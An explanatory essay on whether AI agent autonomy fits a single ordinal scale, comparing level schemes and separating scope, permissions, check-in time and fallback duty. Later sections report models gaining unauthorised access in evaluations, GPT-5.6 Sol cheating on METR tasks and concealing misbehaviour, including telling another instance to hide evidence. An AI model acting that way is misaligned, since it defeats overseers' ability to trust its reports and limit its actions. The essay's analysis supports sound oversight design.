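# Can the autonomy of an AI agent be captured by a single ordinal scale?

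## What an autonomy level claims about an agent

An AI agent is a software system built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment through tools, which are pieces of software such as a web browser, a payment interface or a program that executes code. A chatbot that only answers questions produces text for a person to read, whereas an agent can also send an email, run a database command or place an order. Many of the people who build, buy and regulate agents use an autonomy level to describe how much each one does on its own. An autonomy level is a single rank on an ordered list, where a higher rank means more autonomy. Critics reply that autonomy combines several properties that can vary independently, so a single rank cannot capture them all.

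Usage of the word "agent" also varies, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds no standard definition. It quotes OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. Because OpenAI's definition includes independence, a system that asks before every step might not qualify. Under the broader definition given above, such a system is an agent with little freedom.

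Five invented agents will serve as examples:

- The invoice checker compares invoices with orders and flags mismatches, day and night, with nobody standing by.
- The database assistant holds administrator credentials, which would let it change or delete anything in a company's database, and it asks a person before every command.
- The research agent works for a day in a sandbox (a closed computing environment whose contents cannot affect outside systems) and picks its own questions.
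- The purchasing agent buys from a fixed list within a spending limit and reports to a person every hour.
- The unattended purchasing agent has the same list and the same limit, but it sends no reports and nobody is on call.

### Order without step sizes

A list of levels is an ordinal scale, which means that its values have an order but the steps between them have no defined size. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the comparisons needed to build them. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, requires only telling whether two things are the same. An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, also requires telling which of two things has more of the quality being measured. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, further requires telling whether differences are equal.

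Anyone who assigns autonomy levels to a group of agents makes two claims about them. The first is that any two agents can be compared, so either one is more autonomous than the other or they are equally autonomous. The second is that the order is transitive: if a ranks above b and b above c, then a ranks above c. Numbers always have these properties, but agents may not. According to the summary *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, the physicist Norman Campbell held that somebody must first demonstrate, by some operation on the things themselves, that the relation between them is transitive and asymmetrical (if a ranks above b, then b does not rank above a). Numbering five descriptions from 1 to 5 does not demonstrate either property.

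An ordinal scale gives no information about the size of its steps, so a move from level 4 to level 5 need not add as much autonomy as a move from level 1 to level 2. By Stevens's test, any renumbering that keeps the order leaves the scale intact, so levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 3, 4, 10. If one firm has an agent at level 1 and another at level 5, and a second firm has two agents at level 3, the average is 3 in both firms. After the renumbering, it is 5.5 in the first firm and still 3 in the second, though the agents have not changed. Stevens did not want to outlaw averages of ranks, which he thought often led to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

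### Five levels defined by the user's role

Today's schemes descend from a list of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The levels range from a human doing all the deciding and acting to a computer doing all of it.

The much-cited paper *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It defines each level by the role left to the user, who is whoever made the original request, whether a person or another AI agent.

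| Level | User's role | What the user can still do | Systems that Feng and colleagues place here (as of June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the whole task, call on the agent for pieces of it, approve any action it proposes | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan and the agent's work directly, divide up the tasks, take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
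| 3 | Consultant | Give advice and preferences, pause the agent, request changes; there may be no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Choose in advance which actions need approval, approve or reject them, supply missing passwords | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log, press an emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist, Voyager |

To show that the levels are a design choice, Feng and colleagues vary only the level. The agent has the same model, tools and computer each time, and the user always asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The progression is clearest in how the plan is made and changed. At level 1 the user makes the plan, and the agent suggests search queries or code along the way. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan and the user rewrites it by hand. At level 3 the user can only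 ask for changes, and the agent revises the plan. At level 4 the agent shows the user its plan but does not wait for comments. At level 5 the agent revises the plan as it goes, and the user can follow the work in a log.

The levels also differ in how the agent handles obstacles. When the level 2 agent finds an article behind a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The level 4 agent asks for a password when it reaches a login screen and skips anything else it cannot open. The level 5 agent keeps trying solutions or works around the obstacle without ever asking the user.

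A scale also needs a procedure for placing agents on it. Feng and colleagues sketch one called an assisted evaluation, which starts with a pass mark for a set of test tasks. The tester first runs the agent without a user, and an agent that reaches the pass mark on every task counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user joins in, at first only approving and rejecting, then giving advice, then sharing the work, until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. An agent may need help because its designers told it to ask or because it is not good enough to finish alone, and the test can give a low level in both cases. The scheme, however, depends on separating autonomy from capability, which is what an agent succeeds at when it tries, whatever it is allowed to do.

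Placing the five example agents takes some judgement. The database assistant takes no action without approval, so it belongs at level 1, assuming its user also decides what work needs doing. The purchasing agent fits level 4 best, though only loosely, if it asks for a decision whenever an order would fall outside its list or its limit. Its hourly report is not a request for approval, and observers at level 5 can read logs too. The agent belongs at level 4 because somebody can still answer it and change what it does.

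The unattended purchasing agent belongs at level 5, and so does the research agent if nobody can redirect it during its day of work. Feng and colleagues put The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, at this level. They mention a sandbox as one circumstance that might justify building a level 5 agent.

The invoice checker also reaches level 5, because it runs without any user. It closely resembles an example in the same paper, an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. In the paper's terms, that agent has high autonomy but low "agency", the capacity to act intentionally, which a short list of tools restricts. The fuller description of level 5 fits the invoice checker less well, because agents at that level plan over long periods and the invoice checker doesn't plan at all.

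The result is one agent at level 1, one at level 4 and three at level 5. The agent with access to the whole database is at level 1, while one that can only flag invoices is at level 5, along with one that sets its own research questions. These ranks are correct under the definition in use, which counts user involvement and treats tools separately, under agency. But a reader who takes the rank as a summary of everything "autonomy" suggests will be misled.

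### Other scales, other orders

Lassiter and Bent survey four autonomy scales, including the one just described. Of the other three, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's has five levels, adapted from those used for driving automation, and grades an agent by how many tasks it performs alone. Morris and colleagues also use five levels, but they grade the role of the AI, from tool to fully autonomous agent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses four, from a system that only makes recommendations to one that acts with no human involvement. The survey also reproduces eleven graded lists for related qualities, among them generality, goal complexity and five components of intentionality.

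That comparison does not include every scale. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses a scale of six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and discusses a ten-level scale for robots. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) grades a system separately on seven dimensions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy an organisation allows it. It says that some organisations will prefer a different number of levels.

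Some of these scales appear to put agents in different orders. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a level 1 agent carries out a single automated task, and a level 2 agent carries out a range of tasks while the person in charge stays engaged and ready to take control. On a plain reading, the invoice checker belongs at level 1 and the purchasing agent, which selects, orders and reports, at level 2. Feng and colleagues' definitions put the invoice checker at level 5 and the purchasing agent at level 4. Renumbering the levels while preserving their order changes nothing of substance, so it cannot reconcile these rankings. Both may be sound ordinal scales, but then they rank different things.

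Two people using different scales could both rate the same agents "level 2" and have established quite different facts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that send email, execute commands on a computer and manage files. It judged that they appear to operate at level 2 of Mirsky's scale, because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. An agent at Mirsky's level 3 would notice this and hand control to a human unprompted. A rating on Feng and colleagues' scale would depend instead on whether the owner can take over the work, approve parts of it or only watch.

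### Five properties and three separate claims

Critics of single ranks point to properties like these:

- Action scope is the set of actions that an agent's tools and credentials make technically possible, and the things those actions can affect.
- Permissions are the part of the action scope that the agent may use without asking anyone.
- Duration without check-in is the time, or the number of actions, that passes before a person must look or answer.
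- Goal-setting latitude is how far the agent may choose or change what it is trying to achieve.
- Fallback responsibility is the duty to notice that the agent has failed and to bring the situation back to a safe state.

Arguments against autonomy levels often conflate three claims: that autonomy consists of several properties, that merging them into one rank loses information, and that the lost information matters for safety. The second and third claims each depend on the one before but do not follow from it, so all three need their own arguments.

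Agents that match in some respects and differ in others provide evidence that autonomy involves several properties. The two purchasing agents have the same action scope, permissions and goal, but one reports hourly to somebody who can respond and the other runs with nobody on call. They show that duration and fallback responsibility can change while the other three properties stay the same. Because both change at once, the example doesn't show whether either can change without the other.

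Even if autonomy consists of five properties, a single rank might lose no information. For example, a company could offer its agents in three standard packages, each with a wider action scope, broader permissions, longer unattended runs, more freedom over goals and less recovery work for the customer than the one below it. Anyone who knew the package number could then look up all five values. Definitions of the properties can't show whether real agents follow this pattern, so we would have to examine the agents in use.

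Losing information doesn't have to make anyone less safe, either. A hospital might use levels only to decide which agents its engineers inspect first, then have them check every agent's credentials, permissions and emergency arrangements by hand. The level doesn't show how the invoice checker and the research agent differ, but the engineers would find out before anybody relied on either. If the hospital exempted level 1 agents from inspection, however, the database assistant would go into service without anyone examining its administrator credentials, and one hasty approval of the wrong command could delete the patient records.

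## What an agent can reach and what it may do without asking

Exempting level 1 agents from inspection goes wrong in the hospital because level 1 describes how often an agent asks for permission, while the damage it can do depends on what its credentials reach. The database assistant's credentials open everything, but it would also be at level 1 if they opened only a single test table.

To keep these two facts apart, it helps to be strict about what an action is. An action here means an operation together with its target and any amount involved. Deleting a test table and deleting the patient records are therefore two actions, and so are an order for 50 dollars and an order for 50,000. Reading a file is an action too, because it can disclose private information even though it changes nothing. Everything an agent could do then belongs to one large set with three parts:

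- S is the agent's action scope, which contains everything that is technically possible for it.
- P contains the agent's permissions, the actions in S that need nobody's approval.
- Q contains the actions in S that the agent may take once somebody approves.
- F contains the rest of S, which the agent may not take but still could.

P, Q and F do not overlap, and together they make up the whole scope, so S = P ∪ Q ∪ F. For the five example agents, assuming that the purchasing agents know their list and limit only from written instructions, the sets look like this:

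| Agent | S: possible | P: without asking | Q: with approval | F: forbidden but possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | Read invoices and orders, write flags | All of S | Nothing | Nothing |
| Database assistant | Read, change or delete anything in the database | Nothing | All of S | Nothing |
| Research agent | Anything the sandbox allows | All of S | Nothing | Nothing |
| Purchasing agent | Any order the payment account can cover | Listed items within the limit | Other orders, if it asks about them | Nothing else |
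| Unattended purchasing agent | The same | The same | Nothing | All other orders |

The database assistant can reach the whole database but may do nothing there without asking, while the invoice checker can reach very little but may use all of it freely. The purchasing agents share S and P but differ in Q, because an agent with nobody on call cannot get approval for anything. Counting the actions in S would not measure an agent's reach, since one action that deletes the patient records matters more than a thousand that read the canteen menu.

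A phrase like "may buy office supplies" is too vague to sort actions into these sets. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission state the resource, the operation, any limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and what approval the agent needs. One permission might let the purchasing agent order paper from a named supplier, for up to 200 dollars, until the end of the year, with no approval needed and no right to pass the permission on.

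### Removing a credential and adding an instruction

An instruction can reduce an agent's permissions but not its action scope. Suppose the hospital decides that the database assistant should never delete records. An engineer can revoke its right to delete, which removes every deletion from S. Or the engineer can forbid deletions in the agent's prompt (the written instructions that its model receives), which moves them from Q to F and leaves S unchanged. If the assistant had been free to delete without asking, the same instruction would have removed deletions from P.

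The difference matters when a model misreads its prompt or follows contrary instructions that it finds in a document. The agent can then delete records only if it still has the right to delete. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a language model that is instructed to act as a research analyst but may still be able to construct a share order or call some other tool. Shajari concludes that role prompts can steer behaviour but do not by themselves set an enforceable boundary.

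Some controls are harder to classify. The engineer might leave the credentials alone and send every command through a gateway, a separate program that refuses deletions. This makes deletion technically impossible, and so shrinks S, only if the agent can't alter the gateway and has no other route to the database.

The rule that the database assistant must ask first raises the same problem. If only the prompt tells it to ask, it could still run any command without asking. If a separate program keeps the credentials and runs a command only after a person clicks a button, the agent cannot run any command on its own. Both versions would have the same entries in the table above and the same level, so a full description has to include what enforces the rule.

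Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its job requires. Applied strictly, it would leave F almost empty, because engineers would remove forbidden actions from S instead of just prohibiting them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes this as rarely achieved in practice. It also cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Engineers therefore can't count on an agent to leave unneeded access unused.

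### The calculator agent and the agent that keeps asking

Feng and colleagues contrast the calculator agent described earlier with an agent that has many tools and asks its user for feedback. The calculator agent can only do sums, and it may do all of them, so P equals S and broader permissions would add nothing. The second agent has a far larger scope but involves its user more, so Feng and colleagues give it higher agency and lower autonomy. They conclude that agency and autonomy are distinct levers for governing an agent.

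Their example separates reach from user involvement, but it doesn't quite separate reach from permissions. They say the second agent asks because feedback helps it choose better actions later, and they mention no rule against acting alone. An agent that may act alone but prefers to ask has a large P and uses little of it, whereas an agent that must ask has an empty P. The two agents' logs could look identical for weeks, but if the user doesn't answer, the one that may act alone can continue and the other has to wait.

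With a small change, the example also applies to permissions. If the well-equipped agent needs approval for every action, it has a wide scope but no permissions, like the database assistant. The calculator agent has a narrow scope but full permissions, like the invoice checker. So we can't infer either property from the other.

Action scope is close to what Safin and Balta (2026) call agency, though the two can differ. Their paper, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, defines agency as what a system can perceive and affect, but under this definition a new tool increases agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish in the task at hand. The right to delete records therefore doesn't increase the agency of a system whose task is to look up addresses. Action scope still includes that right, because a mistaken deletion does the same harm whether or not the task called for deleting anything.

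### Reversibility belongs to the action

If the database assistant deletes a table that has no backup, the data are lost whether it acted alone or the head of the department approved the command. Approval may prevent a bad deletion, but it doesn't make a deletion easier to undo.

Safin and Balta argue that whether a person must approve an action is part of the autonomy design, while whether anyone can undo it depends on how the tool works and how hard a rollback is in practice. They use reversibility to separate the top two of their five levels of agency. An agent at level 4 makes changes that are easy to undo, such as a pending case note that a caseworker can still amend. An agent at level 5 makes changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final filing, which may take a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse.

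Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A delete command can be undone only while a good backup exists. Engineers can therefore make an agent's actions safer without changing its permissions, for instance by keeping better backups.

*Separating Capability from Permission* defines five levels of allowed autonomy. At the third, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the harm. The paper treats a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible, because the repository keeps earlier versions, and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Read literally, the rule could put a coding agent that never asks for approval at the same level as a chemical-plant agent that always does. Yet if a supervisor at the plant approves the wrong command, nobody can undo it. The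 level shows that each agent has some safeguard, but not which one.

### Levels A0 to A4 beside a list of permitted actions

Shajari's scheme, worked out in detail for agents that trade shares, defines autonomy "independently from action permission". The person or firm that authorises an agent fills in an eleven-part record. One part lists the kinds of action the agent may take, and a separate part sets its autonomy level. Others cover value limits, approval requirements, delegation and expiry. The autonomy levels concern consequential actions, meaning those that change a governed resource or have a material effect on the outside world.

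| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose actions, without causing any consequential effect itself |
| A2 | Carry out a consequential action only after a person, or an equivalent outside check, confirms it |
| A3 | Carry out consequential actions alone within set limits |
| A4 | Carry out such actions and delegate limited authority to other agents |

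In a sample record, the agent may place orders for three named shares, up to 30,000 dollars per order, at a maximum level of A3, and it needs human approval above 20,000 dollars. If the scheme's other conditions hold, an order for 15,000 dollars of one of these shares goes ahead and belongs to P, while an order for 25,000 waits for a person and belongs to Q. The scheme rejects an order for 35,000, and an order for options of any size, even if the broker would accept both. These two orders belong to F if the agent has any route to the broker that bypasses the scheme's controls. Otherwise they are outside S.

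Level and permission are only partly separate. At A2 every consequential action needs approval, so P contains no such actions, however many kinds of action the record lists as permitted. Raising the same agent from A2 to A3 moves orders of up to 20,000 dollars from Q to P without changing that list. What the agent may do without asking therefore depends on the list, the level and the approval threshold together. Shajari does not assume that the parts of the record are independent or present the five levels as universal.

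Keeping separate entries is still useful. If the evidence that the agent can trade safely no longer holds, for example because the market has become much more volatile, the sample rules lower the agent to A1, cut its order limit to 1,000 dollars and require human approval. The agent keeps its model, tools and credentials. Its permissions have shrunk, but its action scope has shrunk only if it cannot bypass the scheme's controls to reach the broker.

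Permissions can also go out of date. In an example Shajari takes from the security organisation OWASP, a procurement agent gets authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then drops, and the purchase goes through on the old authorisation. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority, so that a gateway rejects an order authorised under version 41 once version 42 applies. In tests with a simulated broker, the gateway rejected outdated orders. Shajari wrote the test scenarios alongside the software, so they show that a program can keep and apply such a record, but not whether firms that use the scheme lose less than firms that don't.

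### An agent that can grant itself access

Administrator credentials often let their holder create accounts and give them new rights. If the database assistant can do this, a list of what it can do today understates its action scope. Each new right allows further actions, which may include granting more rights. Since no technical barrier stops the agent from taking these steps, every action it can reach through them belongs in S.

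Permissions need not grow in the same way. Shajari lists changing credentials and delegating authority as actions separate from trading, and the sample record forbids the agent to change credentials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for explicit authorisation whenever an agent gains further access, instead of relying on broad permissions given at deployment. Under either rule, an agent can have a very wide scope but few permissions, so scope and permissions remain distinct.

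An agent's permissions eventually stop adding any limits beyond the technical ones if the agent may grant itself access and may also use whatever access it has. Each grant enlarges P, until P contains everything the agent can reach through a chain of such grants.

Delegation raises a similar danger, because an agent could give a helper more authority than it has itself. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a formal rule that the authority an agent delegates must be a subset of what it has left, so a chain of delegation can never produce more authority than it started with. The rule depends on no agent being able to edit the record of permissions, since an agent that could edit it could give itself any permission. The proposed system also rejects any action that nobody declared in advance and allows only humans to create agents.

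Without such a rule, agents may be too permissive. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test called ClawArena-Team, in which models directing subagents (agents that do part of a task for another agent) tended to grant them too much access to the shared workspace.

### When operators are wrong about an agent's reach

Sorting actions into P, Q and F requires knowing what is in S, which can be hard. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an agent may act under its user's authority or under its own identity, and it gets its permissions for different resources through many separate mechanisms. An operator who checks only one may miss what another allows.

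If operators overestimate what an agent can do, some of its tasks will fail and they will probably find out why. An agent that can do more than they believe may be able to take actions that nobody has considered allowing or forbidding. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security evaluations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the evaluations had internet access by mistake.

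The research agent's operators let it do anything for a day because they believe that the sandbox is closed. If they are wrong and the sandbox has an open connection, S includes actions on outside systems from the first minute. P depends on how they worded the permission. If they allowed "anything inside the sandbox", the new actions fall into F. If they allowed "anything you can reach", the new actions fall into P, although nobody meant to allow them. The agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale with or without the connection, because nobody is directing it.

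A rule that blocks every action not on an approved list can protect operators who don't know the full extent of S. But the rule has to cover every route out of the sandbox, and nobody will have thought to cover a forgotten connection. If the rule is only a line in the prompt, the agent can still take unapproved actions.

### How far the two properties can vary separately

A firm might authorise the purchasing agent to order from a supplier with whom it has no account, in which case the agent can't use the permission. Shajari builds this limit into the trading scheme, where a request can proceed only if it is both permitted and technically feasible. A trading agent may have authority to place an order but lack the funds to pay for it. An agent's effective permissions are therefore the part of its written permissions that falls within its action scope, S.

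What an agent can reach and what it may do without asking are partly dependent, because permission applies only to actions the agent can take. For any one action, the agent can take it and may do so without asking, can take it but needs approval or is forbidden to, or can't take it. An agent that can take ten actions could have any of 1,024 sets of actions it may take without asking, from none to all ten. If an agent can take no actions, the only possible set is the empty one.

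Safin and Balta recommend another connection as good design. They would give less agency to an agent that works with less human involvement, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. *Separating Capability from Permission* similarly caps an agent's allowed autonomy according to its capability. Firms can ignore either recommendation, and some may well let a weak agent use powerful tools without asking. But permission has no effect when the agent lacks the means to act on it.

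In a survey of real agents, scope and permissions would tend to rise together to some extent by definition, because an agent with a narrow scope can't have broad permissions. Evidence that the two vary separately would have to come from agents with a wide scope. The database assistant, for example, can alter every record but may alter none without approval, and a firm could permit an identical agent to alter them all without approval.

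## Time without a check-in and responsibility for recovery

A firm that lets an agent alter any record without approval has decided what the agent can access and what it may do. The firm must still decide how long the agent may work before someone checks on it, and who repairs the database if the agent corrupts it. Some roboticists treat the length of time without a check as the core of autonomy. Feng and colleagues cite a broad definition from robotics, the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of time".

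An agent's time without a check-in ends when a person must look at its work or answer it. An observer at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale may read the agent's log, but the agent continues if nobody does, so the log does not limit this time. The purchasing agent's hourly report counts as a check-in only if someone is responsible for reading it. If the reports go to a mailbox that nobody opens, the agent works alone for as long as the unattended purchasing agent does.

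### Thirty minutes, 600 actions and four hours of human work

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a fault in some software and comes back when it has finished. Two minutes into the job, the agent deletes a folder that it should have kept. The server holds deleted files for ten minutes and then erases them. Four quantities describe this run, and people easily confuse them:

- The clock time is 30 minutes.
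- The number of actions is 600, because the agent takes one every three seconds.
- The time a skilled human would need for the same repair is four hours.
- The time in which a person could still intervene usefully is ten minutes from the deletion. It ends 18 minutes before the programmer returns.

We can measure how long an agent goes without a check-in only by clock time or by number of actions, and the two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that reads a warehouse thermometer every ten minutes through an eight-hour night runs 16 times as long as the repair agent but takes only 48 actions. Which of the two goes longer without a check-in depends on the unit, so even this one property has no single ranking until someone chooses a unit. The database assistant takes no actions between check-ins, yet hours may pass between them if the person who approves its commands is at lunch.

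A short time limit can still allow a fast agent many actions. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 200 actions in ten minutes, and ten subagents at that pace take 2,000. A limit on the number of actions can also allow more than intended if the operator counts commands instead. A script that deletes 500 tables performs 500 actions in the sense used here, but the log may record it as one command.

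Clock time can also fall as models improve. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The timings come from OpenAI's own simulations. If people check only at the end of each task, the stronger model works alone for about half as long.

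Whether a check-in comes soon enough depends on how long the damage stays repairable. Let T be the time between check-ins, r the time a person needs to respond, and w the time in which a mistake can still be corrected. A mistake made just after one check-in goes unseen until the next, so people can correct every mistake only if T + r ≤ w. Suppose the purchasing agent places one order a minute and reports every 60 minutes, its supervisor needs five minutes to respond, and the supplier accepts cancellations for 15 minutes. If all 60 orders in an hour are wrong, the supervisor can cancel only the last ten. The firm could fix this by having the agent report every ten minutes, or it could leave the agent and its check-ins unchanged and find a supplier that accepts cancellations for 65 minutes.

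### What METR's time horizon measures

The time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is based on how long a skilled human would need for a task. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. On its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks leading models, the Berkeley research organisation METR asks whether a horizon of "12 hours" means that a model can work alone for that long, and answers "No".

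*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the human time. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A curve of this kind has the form

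p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, p(t) is the chance of success, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The agent's own running time appears nowhere in the formula.

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. If a model with a 12-hour horizon works four times as fast as a human, it needs about three hours for a task that takes a human 12 hours, and it has a predicted 50% chance of success. An operator who let it run for 12 hours because of its horizon would misjudge both how long it needs and how reliable it is.

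An agent with a two-hour horizon can also fail at shorter tasks. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 99% horizon would be more useful to somebody who plans to leave an agent alone, but METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

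Running for a long time doesn't give an agent a long horizon, either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a clerk needs two minutes to check an invoice, the invoice checker does two-minute tasks, however many months it runs. The database assistant could use the model with the longest horizon and still run only briefly between check-ins, because it stops before every command.

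The horizons have grown quickly and become harder to measure. The 2025 paper put leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to the news site The Decoder. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

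Cheating makes the figures less certain still. METR (2026), in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

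| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's capability update for the last quarter of the year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

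Critics doubt that we could learn much about real work even from a precise horizon. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: software can score them all automatically, none involve other agents, and very few are "punishing". A long horizon is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which one bad action does lasting damage. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there complete far shorter research tasks than the benchmark suggests. METR accepts part of this criticism, having found that agents do worse on messier tasks. We need usage data on approvals and interruptions to answer the separate question of how long people actually leave agents alone.

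### Noticing, acting and answering for the loss

Fallback responsibility involves two duties, detecting a failure and acting on it, which can fall to different people or systems. If either comes too late, somebody still has to answer for the loss. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40. A monitoring program may flag the order as unusually large, and a buyer on call may cancel it. If the buyer is too slow, the firm pays the supplier.

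An agent can ask for help only with the failures it recognises. A level 4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale asks for help when it lacks a password, but it can place the order for 400 chairs without meeting any such obstacle if chairs are on the list and the price is within the limit. It then has no reason to call anybody, so a person who waits for its call will not be alerted to the order.

Worse, an agent's own reports can be unreliable because the agent is hiding misbehaviour. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence. To notice failures, a supervisor should therefore get the list of orders directly from the payment account instead of relying on the agent's summary.

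Acting on a failure takes access, skill and time. The observer at level 5 has only an emergency off-switch, which prevents further orders but doesn't cancel the order for the chairs. Stopping an agent can even make matters worse. If it is moving patient records between two databases and deletes each record from the old one before writing it to the new one, a stop between those two steps leaves a record in neither. Somebody may then have to finish the move or reverse it to reach a safe state. The research agent's operators have much less to do, because they can discard the whole sandbox, provided it really is closed.

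Someone must still answer for a loss when nobody is on call. If nobody notices the unattended purchasing agent's mistake or cancels the order, the firm still owes the supplier for 400 chairs. Listing "nobody" as responsible for fallback is therefore correct for noticing the mistake and acting on it, but wrong for paying the bill. On the view that only people can hold responsibility, software could take over noticing and acting on mistakes but could never answer for the loss.

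### Who takes over when an automated car fails

In driving automation, who acts after a failure can determine a system's level. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. At both level 3 and level 4, the system does all the driving within the conditions its manufacturer has set, such as slow traffic on a motorway. A person using a level 3 feature need not watch the road but must take over when the system signals, which it does at least several seconds before it stops driving. A level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the car to a safe stop itself, for instance on the road shoulder.

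SAE International calls the ability to recover from a failure without a person the primary difference between level 3 and level 4 driving automation. A level 3 car and a level 4 car could drive identically for years and differ only in what happens when something breaks. A level 3 system may pull over by itself in some circumstances, but it stays at level 3 as long as it relies on a person in others.

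The levels describe the role the designers gave the person, whether or not the person performs it. SAE International gives the example of a level 3 user who has fallen asleep but still has the duty to take over. Similarly, a rota can name an on-call buyer without ensuring that the buyer will answer the phone. SAE International also describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so they don't determine who is legally responsible for a crash.

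Designers of agent scales have borrowed from these levels, but SAE International doesn't present them as a ranking. One section of the standard is titled "Level Assignments are Nominal, Rather than Ordinal, and are Never Fractional". In Stevens's terms, the numbers would then only name categories, like numbers on football shirts. SAE International says that a higher level doesn't imply greater merit, more sophisticated technology or later deployment.

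The definitions are nevertheless ordered. The system first takes over steering or speed, then both, then the monitoring of the road, then the fallback, and finally does all of this in any conditions a human driver could manage. A task that the system takes over at one level stays with it at every higher level. The levels can therefore rank systems by how much of the driving they do, though not by how good or advanced they are.

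SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, it merged the division of roles and the conditions in which the system drives into one set of levels. It requires both to describe a feature accurately, except at levels 0 and 5. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather poses a much harder technical problem.

### Changing one property at a time

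The purchasing agent and the unattended purchasing agent differ in how long they run and in whether anyone is on call. Two more versions separate these differences. All four have the same list, the same limit and a supplier that accepts cancellations for two days.

| | A buyer on call can cancel orders | Nobody has the job or the means to cancel orders |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody must read a report every hour | The purchasing agent | A version that reports to a clerk |
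| No reports | A version with an alarm | The unattended purchasing agent |

The version with an alarm may run for weeks before anyone has to look at it. If a separate monitoring program detects an unusual order, it wakes the buyer, who can cancel the order. The other new version reports to a clerk every hour. The clerk must read the report and can pause the agent, but has no access to the supplier's account, and the firm has not made anyone else responsible for cancelling orders.

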